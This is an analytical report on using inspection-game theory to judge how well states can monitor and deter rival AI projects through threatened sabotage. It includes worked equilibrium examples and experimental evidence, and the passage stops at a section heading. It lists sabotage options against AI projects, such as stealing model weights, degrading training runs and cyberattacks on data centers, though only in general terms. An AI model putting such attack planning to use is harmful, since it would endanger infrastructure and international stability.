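# Inspection Games and the Monitoring Needed to Deter AI Projects by Threat of Sabotage

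## The threat of sabotage and what a rival must be able to see

Deterrence means stopping an opponent from doing something by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. In 2025 writers on national security began to apply it to artificial intelligence. A state that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage the project if it passes a stated point, and the rival, expecting the sabotage, would hold back. The threat works only if somebody notices when the project passes that point. Governments have met a similar problem in arms control and in nuclear safeguards (the checks that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons), where an inspector with a limited budget has to catch a party that may gain by cheating. Mathematicians have modeled that contest since the 1960s, using what they call inspection games. These models can be used to calculate how often to inspect and how much cheating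 to expect when inspections cost money.

The best-known version of the sabotage threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it is complete.

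They argue that rivals have reason to fear superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it could threaten the survival of every other state if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to act early in either case. They also have the means, because an AI project is much easier to damage than to protect. The paper estimates that burying a data center deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into several hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still get in. Hendrycks and his coauthors conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, with no treaty needed.

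That conclusion goes somewhat further than the argument supports. Motive and means show that states could sabotage one another's projects, but not that leaders believe in the threat firmly enough to hold back. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more doubtful. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, they cite precedents that include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and the Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. But they also note that most past sabotage took place in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China.

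Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, with the least provocative at the bottom. The table starts from there.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model); quietly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
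| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers at once; threats against assets unrelated to AI |

Most of the recommendations from Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep a dispute on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. States should make the ladder known to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should develop more ways to disrupt a project by hacking, build large data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear attack. They should also let rivals see more, following the example of the Treaty on Open Skies, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their own territory. The most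 novel suggestion, which Hendrycks and colleagues call speculative, is AI-assisted inspection. An AI system inside the data center would read the code and the commands and report only whether the site was creating new destabilizing models. This might protect the rival's secrets, which a human inspector would learn.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that matters a great deal for monitoring. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, stresses that MAIM relies on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. A government is seldom unsure whether it has suffered a nuclear attack, but to enforce MAIM it must act against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, using evidence about activity inside buildings it does not control.

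### What the threat needs in order to deter

Barnett and Scher list several requirements for deterrence by sabotage. With one addition, they come down to five conditions:

- There is a clear threshold, and both sides know which activity would bring sabotage.
- The threatening state can observe that a project has crossed the threshold.
- It has the ability to do enough damage to matter.
- It has the will to do that damage, and the rival believes so.
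- The rival has some assurance that a project which stays below the threshold will be left alone.

Deterrence also requires assurance that a state that complies will not be sabotaged anyway. If sabotage is likely whatever a state does, the state gives something up by complying and gets nothing in return. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to making this point when they say that coordination between states would lower the risk of attacks on data centers that only run consumer services.

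Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the threshold, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI systems assist people. They also defend some vagueness about the threshold. They note that American generals have suggested a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to find out exactly where that line is. This is a fair point about threats, but it is weaker for assurance, because a developer who doesn't know where the line is can't be sure of being on the right side of it. Inspectors also need a rule before they can look for violations of it. From here on, this report therefore treats the sabotage threshold as a stated point in a project's progress, even though a real one might be blurred.

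The other four conditions all depend on observation. A threshold is useless if nobody can see a project cross it. The ability to wreck a training run is of little use if news of the run arrives only after it has finished. Poor observation also weakens the will to act, because leaders will hesitate to order an attack on thin evidence, and their rivals know it. Finally, a monitoring system that repeatedly reports false violations destroys assurance.

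### The parts of observability

"Observability" loosely means how reliably and how soon a rival can tell that a project has crossed the threshold. The term is more useful when split into four quantities that one can estimate separately.

Detection probability is the chance that monitoring reveals a real violation. If monitoring would reveal nine out of ten secret violations, the detection probability is 0.9 and the miss probability, usually written β in the mathematical literature, is 0.1.

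The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that an inspection reports a violation when there is none. Even a small α adds up over repeated inspections. If α is 5 percent, an inspector who checks an innocent project every month has about a 46 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm within the year. That may be tolerable if the response to an alarm is a diplomatic note, but probably not if the response is sabotage.

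Time to detection matters only relative to the response window, w, which is the time between the start of a secret advance and the point at which a response can no longer undo its benefit. Detection, deliberation and the attack must all fit inside this window. Barnett and Scher similarly say that states must detect and respond faster than a rival's "breakout time", the time it needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Nobody knows how long this would be. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give an intelligence recursion months to years, but they report that David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, thinks it could take days to weeks.

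The remaining part is whether the signs a rival can observe track the capabilities it fears, such as designing weapons, breaking into networks or building a successor system. From outside, a rival can see chips, electric power and perhaps training runs, the long computations that produce a model. An inspector might count every chip correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what a system can do. Barnett and Scher give the case of a dangerous ability that needs only a little extra training on top of an existing model, so a rival would get hardly any warning. This part is harder to quantify than the other three, but one can at least ask how well chip counts and the size of training runs have predicted what the resulting models could do.

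### Why there is something to see

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, leaves physical traces because it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. During training, a computer works through a huge body of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights to improve its predictions. A training run of 10^26 operations would take a single Nvidia H100, a data center chip released in 2022, more than 3,000 years at its peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Fifty thousand H100s running at two fifths of their peak speed would take about two months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to pack them close together and join them with very fast connections. The result is a big building, or a cluster of buildings, with a heavy power supply and a lot of waste heat.

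In May 2025, Barnett and Scher judged that rivals could probably see and damage a good deal, because frontier training then needed "many thousands of advanced chips". They warned that both abilities could change. Hendrycks and Khoja also base their argument on the hardware, which is worth billions of dollars and sits in data centers too large and too hot to put underground easily. Some critics say that AI progress is still too hard to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

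### The contest between inspector and inspectee

In an inspection game, the inspector looks for violations and the inspectee may commit them. Each outcome has a payoff for each side, a number for how much that side gains or loses. Suppose the inspectee gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 4 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it complies. Suppose also that every inspection uses some of the inspector's resources and reveals any violation.

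If the inspector never inspects, the inspectee does best to violate. If the inspectee is sure to violate, the inspector does best to inspect, provided that an inspection costs less than the harm it prevents. But if the inspector always inspects, the inspectee does best to comply. The inspector is then paying for inspections that find nothing and does better to stop, at which point the inspectee does best to violate again. So no pair of fixed choices in this game is a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of plans where neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone.

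The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities. If the inspector looks one time in five, at random, a violation gives the inspectee a payoff of 1 with probability 4/5 and -4 with probability 1/5. The average is 0, the same as for compliance, so the inspectee has no reason to prefer either. There is also a violation rate at which the inspector's expected benefit from looking equals the resources it uses. Because looking always uses some resources, that rate is above zero. At these two rates, neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

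The result in this example depends heavily on the 4, the loss from getting caught compared with complying, and some of MAIM's critics doubt that the real number is anywhere near so large. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues, of the research organization RAND, who object that a state which halts its own AI development loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If they are right, that loss is close to 0. A violator then gains on average at any inspection rate short of certainty, so better monitoring can reduce the temptation to violate but not remove it.

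Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all intelligence recursion, to steer its rival toward safer ones. They add that a rival bent on racing would have to spend heavily on defenses even if no attack came. The first argument seems stronger, because a state that avoids only recursion still has other AI work to lose. But it keeps that work only if its rivals leave permitted projects alone. The size of the penalty therefore depends on assurance that they will, which depends in part on how well the inspector can tell a permitted project from a forbidden one.

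### Inspection by agreement and intelligence

A rival can get the observations through an agreement or through intelligence. Under an agreement, the inspectee lets inspectors or their instruments into sites it has declared. Intelligence gathering doesn't need the inspectee's permission and includes hacked phones, intercepted messages and human informants, as well as a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means. Nuclear treaties have used national technical means together with joint verification.

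Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin by spying on rival AI projects. At most AI companies, they write, a spy would need only an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone. The threat of sabotage then gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on espionage alone. Barnett and Scher see a difficulty with relying on espionage at the start, because security at AI projects has to be strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists yet weak enough to let rival governments observe the work. Security that keeps out thieves may also keep out foreign intelligence services, which could look from abroad like the start of a secret project.

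The two sources also tend to have different weaknesses. An inspector on site can ask about an odd reading and get an explanation, which should keep false alarms down, but a visit to a declared data center reveals little about an undeclared one. Intelligence can reach undeclared sites, though the agency that gathers it can rarely say what share of them it would find. It is also awkward to use in public, because a government that shows its evidence may lose the source. An inspectee under an agreement knows roughly how often someone will look, while a target of espionage has to guess.

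As of 6 December 2026, no government appears to have announced a sabotage threshold for AI or accepted inspection of its AI projects by a rival, though a private warning between governments would not be in the news. The United States and China have talked about AI repeatedly this year. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Afterward, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to cover shared testing methods and direct alerts about serious incidents. At Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump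 and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these steps, as described, would let either country look inside the other's data centers, and an alert channel carries only what a government chooses to report. American AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), but those auditors will work under a domestic accord with the White House and will not answer to any foreign state.

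## How often to inspect, and how often rules are broken, when inspection is costly

In the earlier example, the inspector never missed a violation and inspections had no stated cost. In practice, satellites and informants miss things, and a state that watches a rival's AI program has to pay analysts who could have watched something else. If we add a miss probability and an inspection cost to the game, we can calculate how often the inspector should inspect and how often the inspectee will break the rule anyway.

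The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies of inspection games, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

### The two-by-two game

The inspector decides whether to inspect and the inspectee decides whether to violate, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The inspector loses h by inspecting, and an inspection detects a violation with probability 1 − β. The inspectee gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. The inspector loses c from an undetected violation and a smaller amount, a, from a detected one, which can still do harm before anyone stops it and takes effort to stop. We assume for now that inspections never raise false alarms, so an inspectee that complies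 always gets 0.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks | Inspector: −h; inspectee: 0 | Inspector: −h − (1 − β)a − βc; inspectee: βd − (1 − β)b |
| Inspector does not look | Inspector: 0; inspectee: 0 | Inspector: −c; inspectee: d |

As in the earlier example, for every pair of fixed choices, one side would do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium in pure (fixed) strategies. This now depends on two conditions. First, inspecting must be worth its cost when the inspectee violates, so h must be less than (1 − β)(c − a), the average harm that an inspection prevents. Second, a violator must expect a loss if inspected, so β must be small enough that βd − (1 − β)b is negative.

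To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose the inspector looks with probability p. It then catches a violator with probability p(1 − β). Each time it does, the violator forfeits the gain d and loses b on top, so the average payoff from violating is d − p(1 − β)(b + d). Compliance pays 0. The inspectee is indifferent between the two when

p* = d / ((1 − β)(b + d)).

If the inspectee violates with probability q, a look has a q(1 − β) chance of turning a loss of c into a loss of a. On average it saves q(1 − β)(c − a), and it costs h. The inspector is therefore indifferent when

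q* = h / ((1 − β)(c − a)).

Apart from the miss probability, the inspection rate depends only on the inspectee's payoffs, and the violation rate depends only on the inspector's, because in equilibrium each side's rate must leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the inspector looked more often than p*, the inspectee would always comply, and the inspections would be wasted. If the inspectee violated more often than q*, the inspector would always look, and the inspectee would do better to comply.

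Suppose an inspectee gains 3 from an undetected violation and loses 9 from a detected one (d = 3, b = 9). Each inspection costs 1 (h = 1) and has a 50 percent chance of missing a violation (β = 0.5). The inspector loses 100 from an undetected violation and 20 from a detected one (c = 100, a = 20). The inspector then inspects with probability p* = 3/(0.5 × 12) = 50 percent, and the inspectee breaks the rule with probability q* = 1/(0.5 × 80) = 2.5 percent.

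The violation rate is easier to read as a well-informed inspector's estimate of the risk of a violation, since nobody expects a government to decide at random whether to break an agreement. The rate of 2.5 percent applies to each play of the game. If the two sides played a new game every month with the same payoffs, the chance of at least one violation within a year would be about 26 percent.

### Where the formulas stop applying

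Both formulas have to give probabilities below 1. For the inspection rate, that requires β to be less than b/(b + d), which is 75 percent in the example. If inspections missed 80 percent of violations, a violator would get 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 on average even if the inspector looked every time. That is better than complying, so the inspectee would always violate. The inspector would still look, because catching one violation in five is worth far more than the cost of inspecting, but this would only limit the damage.

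Avenhaus derives the same limit in a model of treaty verification that leaves out the cost of inspections. In that model, a state always complies when the miss probability is below b/(b + d). The formula for q* agrees, since it gives zero when h is zero. Below the limit, then, violations occur only because inspections are costly.

If h exceeds (1 − β)(c − a), inspecting is never worthwhile, so the inspector never does it and the inspectee always violates. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, reaches this result for an agency that enforces rules such as pollution or workplace safety standards. The size of the fine then doesn't affect anyone's behavior, because nobody pays it.

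Between these limits, changing one payoff at a time in the example gives the following rates.

| Change | Inspection rate p* | Violation rate q* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.5% |
| Loss if caught doubles (b = 18) | 29% | 2.5% |
| Gain from violating doubles (d = 6) | 80% | 2.5% |
| Cost of an inspection doubles (h = 2) | 50% | 5% |
| Inspector's loss from an undetected violation doubles (c = 200) | 50% | 1.1% |
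| Inspector's loss from a detected violation triples (a = 60) | 50% | 5% |
| Miss probability halves (β = 0.25) | 33% | 1.7% |

Better accuracy is the only change here that lowers both rates. Doubling the penalty reduces what the inspector spends on inspections, but the inspector's average loss stays at 2.5 because a larger share of violations go undetected when it inspects less often. The chance of an undetected violation rises slightly, from about 1.9 to 2.1 percent.

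### Ticket inspectors in Munich

In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Munich's city treasurer had complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus used the story to ask how often the transport association should check its passengers. An honest passenger pays the fare, while a fare dodger pays a fine if checked and nothing otherwise. A check always detects a missing ticket, so β is zero.

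In equilibrium, inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare were 3 euros, the fine 60 and the cost of a check 1.50 (invented figures), inspectors would check 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent would travel without paying. On average, fare dodgers would pay as much as honest passengers, and the fines would exactly cover the cost of the checks.

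Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures for fares, fines and checks roughly fitted the formula for the inspection rate, but the fines did not cover the cost of inspection. He suggests two reasons for the shortfall. The checks were not really random, so habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before being checked. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travel. When a fare dodger spots the inspector and gets off, the inspection has taken place and missed the violation, so the true β was well above zero. A state under surveillance can evade detection in the same way if it learns when its rival will be looking.

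The fine does reduce fare dodging in this model. Doubling it halves both the share of passengers who dodge and the share that inspectors check. Dodging falls because the transport association keeps the money, so a bigger fine makes each check more worthwhile, whereas a state that sabotages its rival's data center collects no fine.

### The penalty paradox

If the inspector gains nothing from the penalty, b drops out of the formula for the violation rate. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general argument on this in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He contrasts someone without an umbrella who stays at home because rain is likely with a driver who speeds when police may be on patrol. The first faces a plain problem of probability, since the rain doesn't respond to what people do, while the driver is playing against police who do respond. Tsebelis called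 analyzing the driver's problem as if it were the rain problem the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy."

He was arguing against the standard economic analysis of crime, which goes back to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. In Becker's analysis, a criminal weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. That chance is taken as fixed, so a heavier penalty must reduce crime. According to Franckx's summary, Becker advised combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching anyone, which saves money on police.

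Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, lets the police respond and reaches the opposite conclusion, that under a wide range of conditions heavier penalties reduce enforcement and leave crime unchanged. In the example above, if the loss when caught doubles from 9 to 18 while the inspector still inspects half the time, a violator's average payoff falls from 0 to −2.25, so the inspectee stops violating. The inspector then finds nothing, so it inspects less often. When the inspection rate has fallen to 29 percent, violating is again no worse than complying, and the violation rate returns to its original level. Tsebelis argues that a government has to change the payoffs of the police to reduce crime.

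The argument drew many replies. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether the game was too simple. William Bianco argued that police and public meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook argued that two players are too few to represent them. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that the result holds in some situations and fails in others, depending on how the players are connected. It fails in the case of the Munich fines.

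Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, raised what seem to be the most damaging objections to the paradox. It disappears if the inspector moves first, by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. It also depends on the choices being all-or-nothing. They compare the criminal with a shopper who must buy fifty apples or none. A small price cut may not change what the shopper buys, although it would have led to a purchase of two or three apples if they were sold singly. If a violator can choose how much to violate, and the inspector how thoroughly to inspect, a heavier penalty does reduce violations. Even with all-or-nothing choices, the paradox holds only for fairly small changes in the payoffs.

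Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered with two more models, one with more than two options for the players and one where each side is unsure of the other's payoffs. Both gave the original result. Franckx later reconciled the two positions for the case where the inspector can't commit to a rate. In his model a person chooses among several levels of spending on compliance, and each level below the full amount carries its own fine. The fines determine which levels the person wavers between, but the inspector's costs and benefits determine how often the person picks each one. So a small change in the fines doesn't affect the violation rate, while a large one can move the person to a different kind of violation. In some cases, if the fine for a minor breach is low enough, the inspector always inspects and the person always commits that breach.

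An AI project could probably violate by degrees, for instance by training a model somewhat larger than the rules allow. That favors Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's view. It also suggests that a graded threat, with the worst sabotage reserved for the most dangerous work, could steer a rival toward lesser violations even if it didn't prevent violations altogether. But a stated threshold makes the choice closer to all-or-nothing, because a project that crosses it even slightly already risks attack.

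### What people do in the laboratory

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the paradox's prediction in an experiment with money at stake. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the experiment, which involved 196 people from a pool of students at the University of Leipzig. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes its design in detail. The subjects first earned money in a quiz, and then the experimenters assigned half of them to be inspectors and half to be inspectees for 30 rounds.

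In each round the computer grouped two inspectees with two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one inspectee and received 10 points for catching a thief. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the light penalty and others with the heavy one, to control for order. The inspectors' payoffs never changed, so in equilibrium half of the inspectees should steal under either penalty. The inspection rate should be 5/6, or 83 percent, under the light penalty and 5/25, or 20 percent, under the heavy one.

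The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds in both versions of the experiment.

| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| 25 points | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

Inspectors did inspect less when the penalty rose, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. In an earlier presentation of the data, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, Rauhut (2006) estimated that the heavy penalty lowered inspection by 15 percentage points, compared with the 63 predicted in equilibrium. Theft, which was predicted not to change, fell by 21 points. Because inspectors kept inspecting more than predicted, stealing under the heavy penalty was worse on average than not stealing, and many inspectees seem to have noticed.

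Rauhut and Junker explain this by limited rationality. They argue that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. They simulated players who estimate the other side's behavior from experience but whose decisions also contain a random element. The simulations matched the experiment when about half of the weight in each decision was random. The general idea is plausible, but I would not rely much on the figure of one half, since they say that their results depend on the kind of randomness they chose.

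 Random choice would also produce a theft rate of 50 percent, which makes it harder to separate equilibrium play from guesswork in this design.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, then varied the inspectors' incentives in a similar game with 200 subjects. In theory, stronger incentives should reduce theft without changing the inspection rate, because potential thieves expect inspectors to be keener to inspect. Theft did fall, but the inspectors also inspected more, so people again responded to their own payoffs as well as to their opponents'.

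Nosenzo and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging compliance*, compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. Bonuses can increase violations if the inspector has to pay one whenever an inspection finds compliance, because inspections then cost more and the inspector carries out fewer of them. In the experiment, fines reduced violations as predicted.

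A more recent experiment points against the idea that inspectors watch less when sanctions are heavier. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross, and another chose the probability of detection, from 25 to 85 percent, with higher probabilities costing more. The sanction ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Enforcers set higher detection probabilities alongside heavier sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. The game differs from Rauhut's because the enforcer saw the sanction before choosing, and a catch protected a donation rather than the enforcer's own income. Still, the result suggests that people who take a rule seriously may both punish harder and watch more closely.

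The potential takers in that experiment knew the sanction but not the chance of detection, and their guesses about detection barely changed with the size of the sanction. If governments reason the same way, a severe threat will not by itself convince a rival that anyone is monitoring it.

Students playing for a few euros are an imperfect stand-in for states. About 31 percent of Friehe and colleagues' subjects were not students, which helps a little, but none of them was deciding on behalf of a government. A government has analysts who can work out the other side's incentives, which might bring it closer to equilibrium than a student making quick decisions. But Rauhut's inspectors learned after every round whether their inspectee had stolen, even if they had not checked, and they still learned only slowly over 30 rounds. A state that doesn't inspect may never find out what it missed, and unlike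 the students, it has to guess its rival's payoffs. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of people's responses than about their size.

### What a harsher sabotage threat would change

With sabotage, b is the damage to the violator's project, and a includes the losses from carrying out the attack and from any retaliation. The gain d could be enormous if the project would bring lasting dominance. With d = 90 and b = 9, the threat deters only if monitoring misses fewer than about 9 percent of violations. A harsher threat does help here, because raising b to 90 would let the inspector miss up to half of them.

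Once the threat is large enough for deterrence to be possible, making it harsher helps much less. It affects the violation rate only by changing the inspector's own payoffs, and it can raise that rate. Suppose a state threatens to bomb a data center instead of hacking it. That might double the violator's loss to 18, but the danger of war might also triple the inspector's loss from a detected violation, a, to 60. The violation rate would then rise from 2.5 to 5 percent. If the bombing undid more of the rival's progress without causing retaliation, a would fall instead, and so would the violation rate.

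A very heavy penalty can also make people reluctant to impose it. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) makes this point about fines when guilt is uncertain. Detecting a violation deters no better than missing it if leaders don't act on what they find. If they acted on only half of the violations they detected, the effective miss probability in the original example would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and even constant inspection would barely be enough to deter.

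It is hard to say how much less a real intelligence service would inspect if the threat were harsher. The Leipzig inspectors cut back by about a quarter of what theory predicts, and the enforcers in the 2026 experiment inspected more. But intelligence services have other targets, and one that finds nothing for years may struggle to defend its budget, so some relaxation seems likely. Cheaper and more accurate observation avoids this problem. If a new instrument halved the cost of an inspection and cut the chance of missing a violation from 50 to 25 percent, the violation rate in the example would fall from 2.5 to about 0.8 percent, with the inspector looking only a third of the time.

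## Announced inspection policies and false alarms

The violation rates calculated so far are above zero because an inspector that expects compliance is tempted to stop inspecting. That temptation would no longer matter if the inspector could commit beforehand to a policy of random inspections and the inspectee believed it, an arrangement game theorists call inspector leadership.

The idea comes from economics, where Heinrich von Stackelberg in 1934 studied firms that commit to a pricing policy before their competitors choose. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler applied the same reasoning to arms control inspections. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) divide leadership into the ability to make a strategy known to the other side and the ability to commit to it. They think leadership suits inspectors because an inspector can publish its plan, while a party that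 means to cheat can't.

### What a binding announcement does

In the earlier example (d = 3, b = 9, h = 1, β = 0.5, c = 100, a = 20), suppose the inspector announces an inspection rate and can't go back on it.

| Announced rate | Violator's average payoff | Inspectee's response | Inspector's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | Violates | 100 |
| 40% | 0.6 | Violates | 84.4 |
| 49% | 0.06 | Violates | 80.9 |
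| 50% | 0 | Complies | 0.5 |
| 51% | −0.06 | Complies | 0.51 |
| 80% | −1.8 | Complies | 0.8 |

The best inspection rate to announce is 50 percent, which is also the rate the inspector uses when it can't commit. Without commitment, the inspectee violates 2.5 percent of the time, and the inspector loses an average of 2.5, with 0.5 from inspecting and 2 from violations. With commitment, the inspector loses only the 0.5 from inspecting. The inspectee gets an average of 0 in both cases, so it has no reason to object to the announcement.

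At exactly 50 percent, though, violating and complying are equally good for the inspectee, so it isn't obvious why it should comply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) argues that the only stable outcome is one in which the inspectee complies at 50 percent. If it sometimes violated at that rate, the inspector would do better to announce a slightly higher one, at which complying is strictly better. But for any rate above 50 percent, a slightly lower rate that is still above 50 would deter violations just as well with fewer inspections, so the inspector would have no best announcement. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose what suits the inspector, and noted that an inspector who doubts this can get almost the same result by adding a tiny margin to the rate.

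A real inspector would want more than a tiny margin because it has to guess the inspectee's payoffs. If the gain from violating were really 6, the inspectee would be certain to violate at an inspection rate of 50 percent, and deterrence would need a rate of 80 percent. Announcing 80 percent from the start lowers the inspector's payoff by an extra 0.3, while guessing too low lowers it by about 80.

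The commitment has to be real, because the inspector is again tempted to stop inspecting once the inspectee complies. Leadership also helps only when the two sides' interests partly overlap. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that an announcement changes nothing in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is always the other's gain, because each side can guarantee itself the same average result whether or not the other knows its strategy. Here both sides lose when the inspector catches a violation, so both can do better if no violation occurs.

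Commitment also removes the penalty paradox, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argued. If the loss when caught doubles to 18, the inspector can announce an inspection probability of 29 percent instead of 50 percent and still get full compliance.

### Adding false alarms

The example assumes that inspections never produce false alarms, but in Avenhaus's model, inspecting a compliant party produces one with probability α. A false alarm lowers the inspectee's payoff by f and the inspector's by e. Inspecting does not itself lower either payoff.

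A compliant inspectee under inspection now loses fα on average, while a violator gets βd − (1 − β)b, as before. Complying is at least as good if −fα ≥ βd − (1 − β)b, which rearranges to

β ≤ (b − fα) / (b + d).

With no false alarms, this equals the limit from the previous section, b/(b + d). False alarms lower the limit because they make compliance less attractive.

They also bring violations back even though inspections are free. If the inspectee were sure to comply, inspections could produce nothing but false alarms, and the inspector would stop. Without commitment, the inspectee therefore violates with probability

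q* = eα / (eα + (1 − β)(c − a)).

The term eα is the inspector's average cost from false alarms each time it checks a compliant party. It takes the place of the inspection cost h in the earlier formula, and it also appears in the denominator because the inspector incurs it only when the inspectee complies. Suppose a false alarm costs the inspector 10 and happens in 5 percent of checks on a compliant party. With the other numbers from the example, the violation rate is about 1.2 percent. If each inspection also costs 1 to carry out, the rate rises to about 3.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent without false alarms.

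### Why the best announced test still raises some false alarms

An inspector can usually reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, but it then misses more violations. The test's error curve gives the miss probability β for each false alarm probability α. It runs from α = 0 and β = 1, for an inspector that never raises an alarm, to α = 1 and β = 0, for one that always does.

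Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which measurements have random error and a violation raises the average reading by 1.5 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely readings scatter). If the inspector sets the alarm level so that the false-alarm probability α is 1 percent, the test misses 80 percent of violations. It misses 56 percent at α = 5 percent and 26 percent at α = 20 percent.

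In Avenhaus's leadership version of the game, the inspector always inspects, and what it announces is the false alarm probability. If α is too low, the test misses so much that the inspectee violates. As α rises, β falls until it meets the compliance condition, and from there on the inspectee complies. Any further increase only brings more false alarms, each of which costs the inspector e. So the best choice is the smallest α that secures compliance. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, express it as the solution of

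−b + (b + d)β(α) + fα = 0,

where β(α) is the error curve. The solution is never α = 0, because a test that never raises an alarm deters nobody.

Suppose again that b = 9 and d = 3, and that a false alarm lowers the inspectee's payoff by only 1. With the test just described, the smallest α that deters a violation is about 1.5 percent. Avenhaus and Krieger report that practitioners usually pick a conventional figure such as 1 or 5 percent. In this example, 1 percent would fail to deter, and 5 percent would raise more than three times as many false alarms as necessary. But an inspector can improve on the conventional figures only if it knows both sides' payoffs, and Avenhaus and Krieger say this is why nobody has yet applied their procedure in practice.

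Officials and political scientists have often criticized such models for assuming that a state might violate a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that the assumption is necessary because showing that a state will comply requires working out what it would get by violating the treaty.

### When a false alarm brings sabotage

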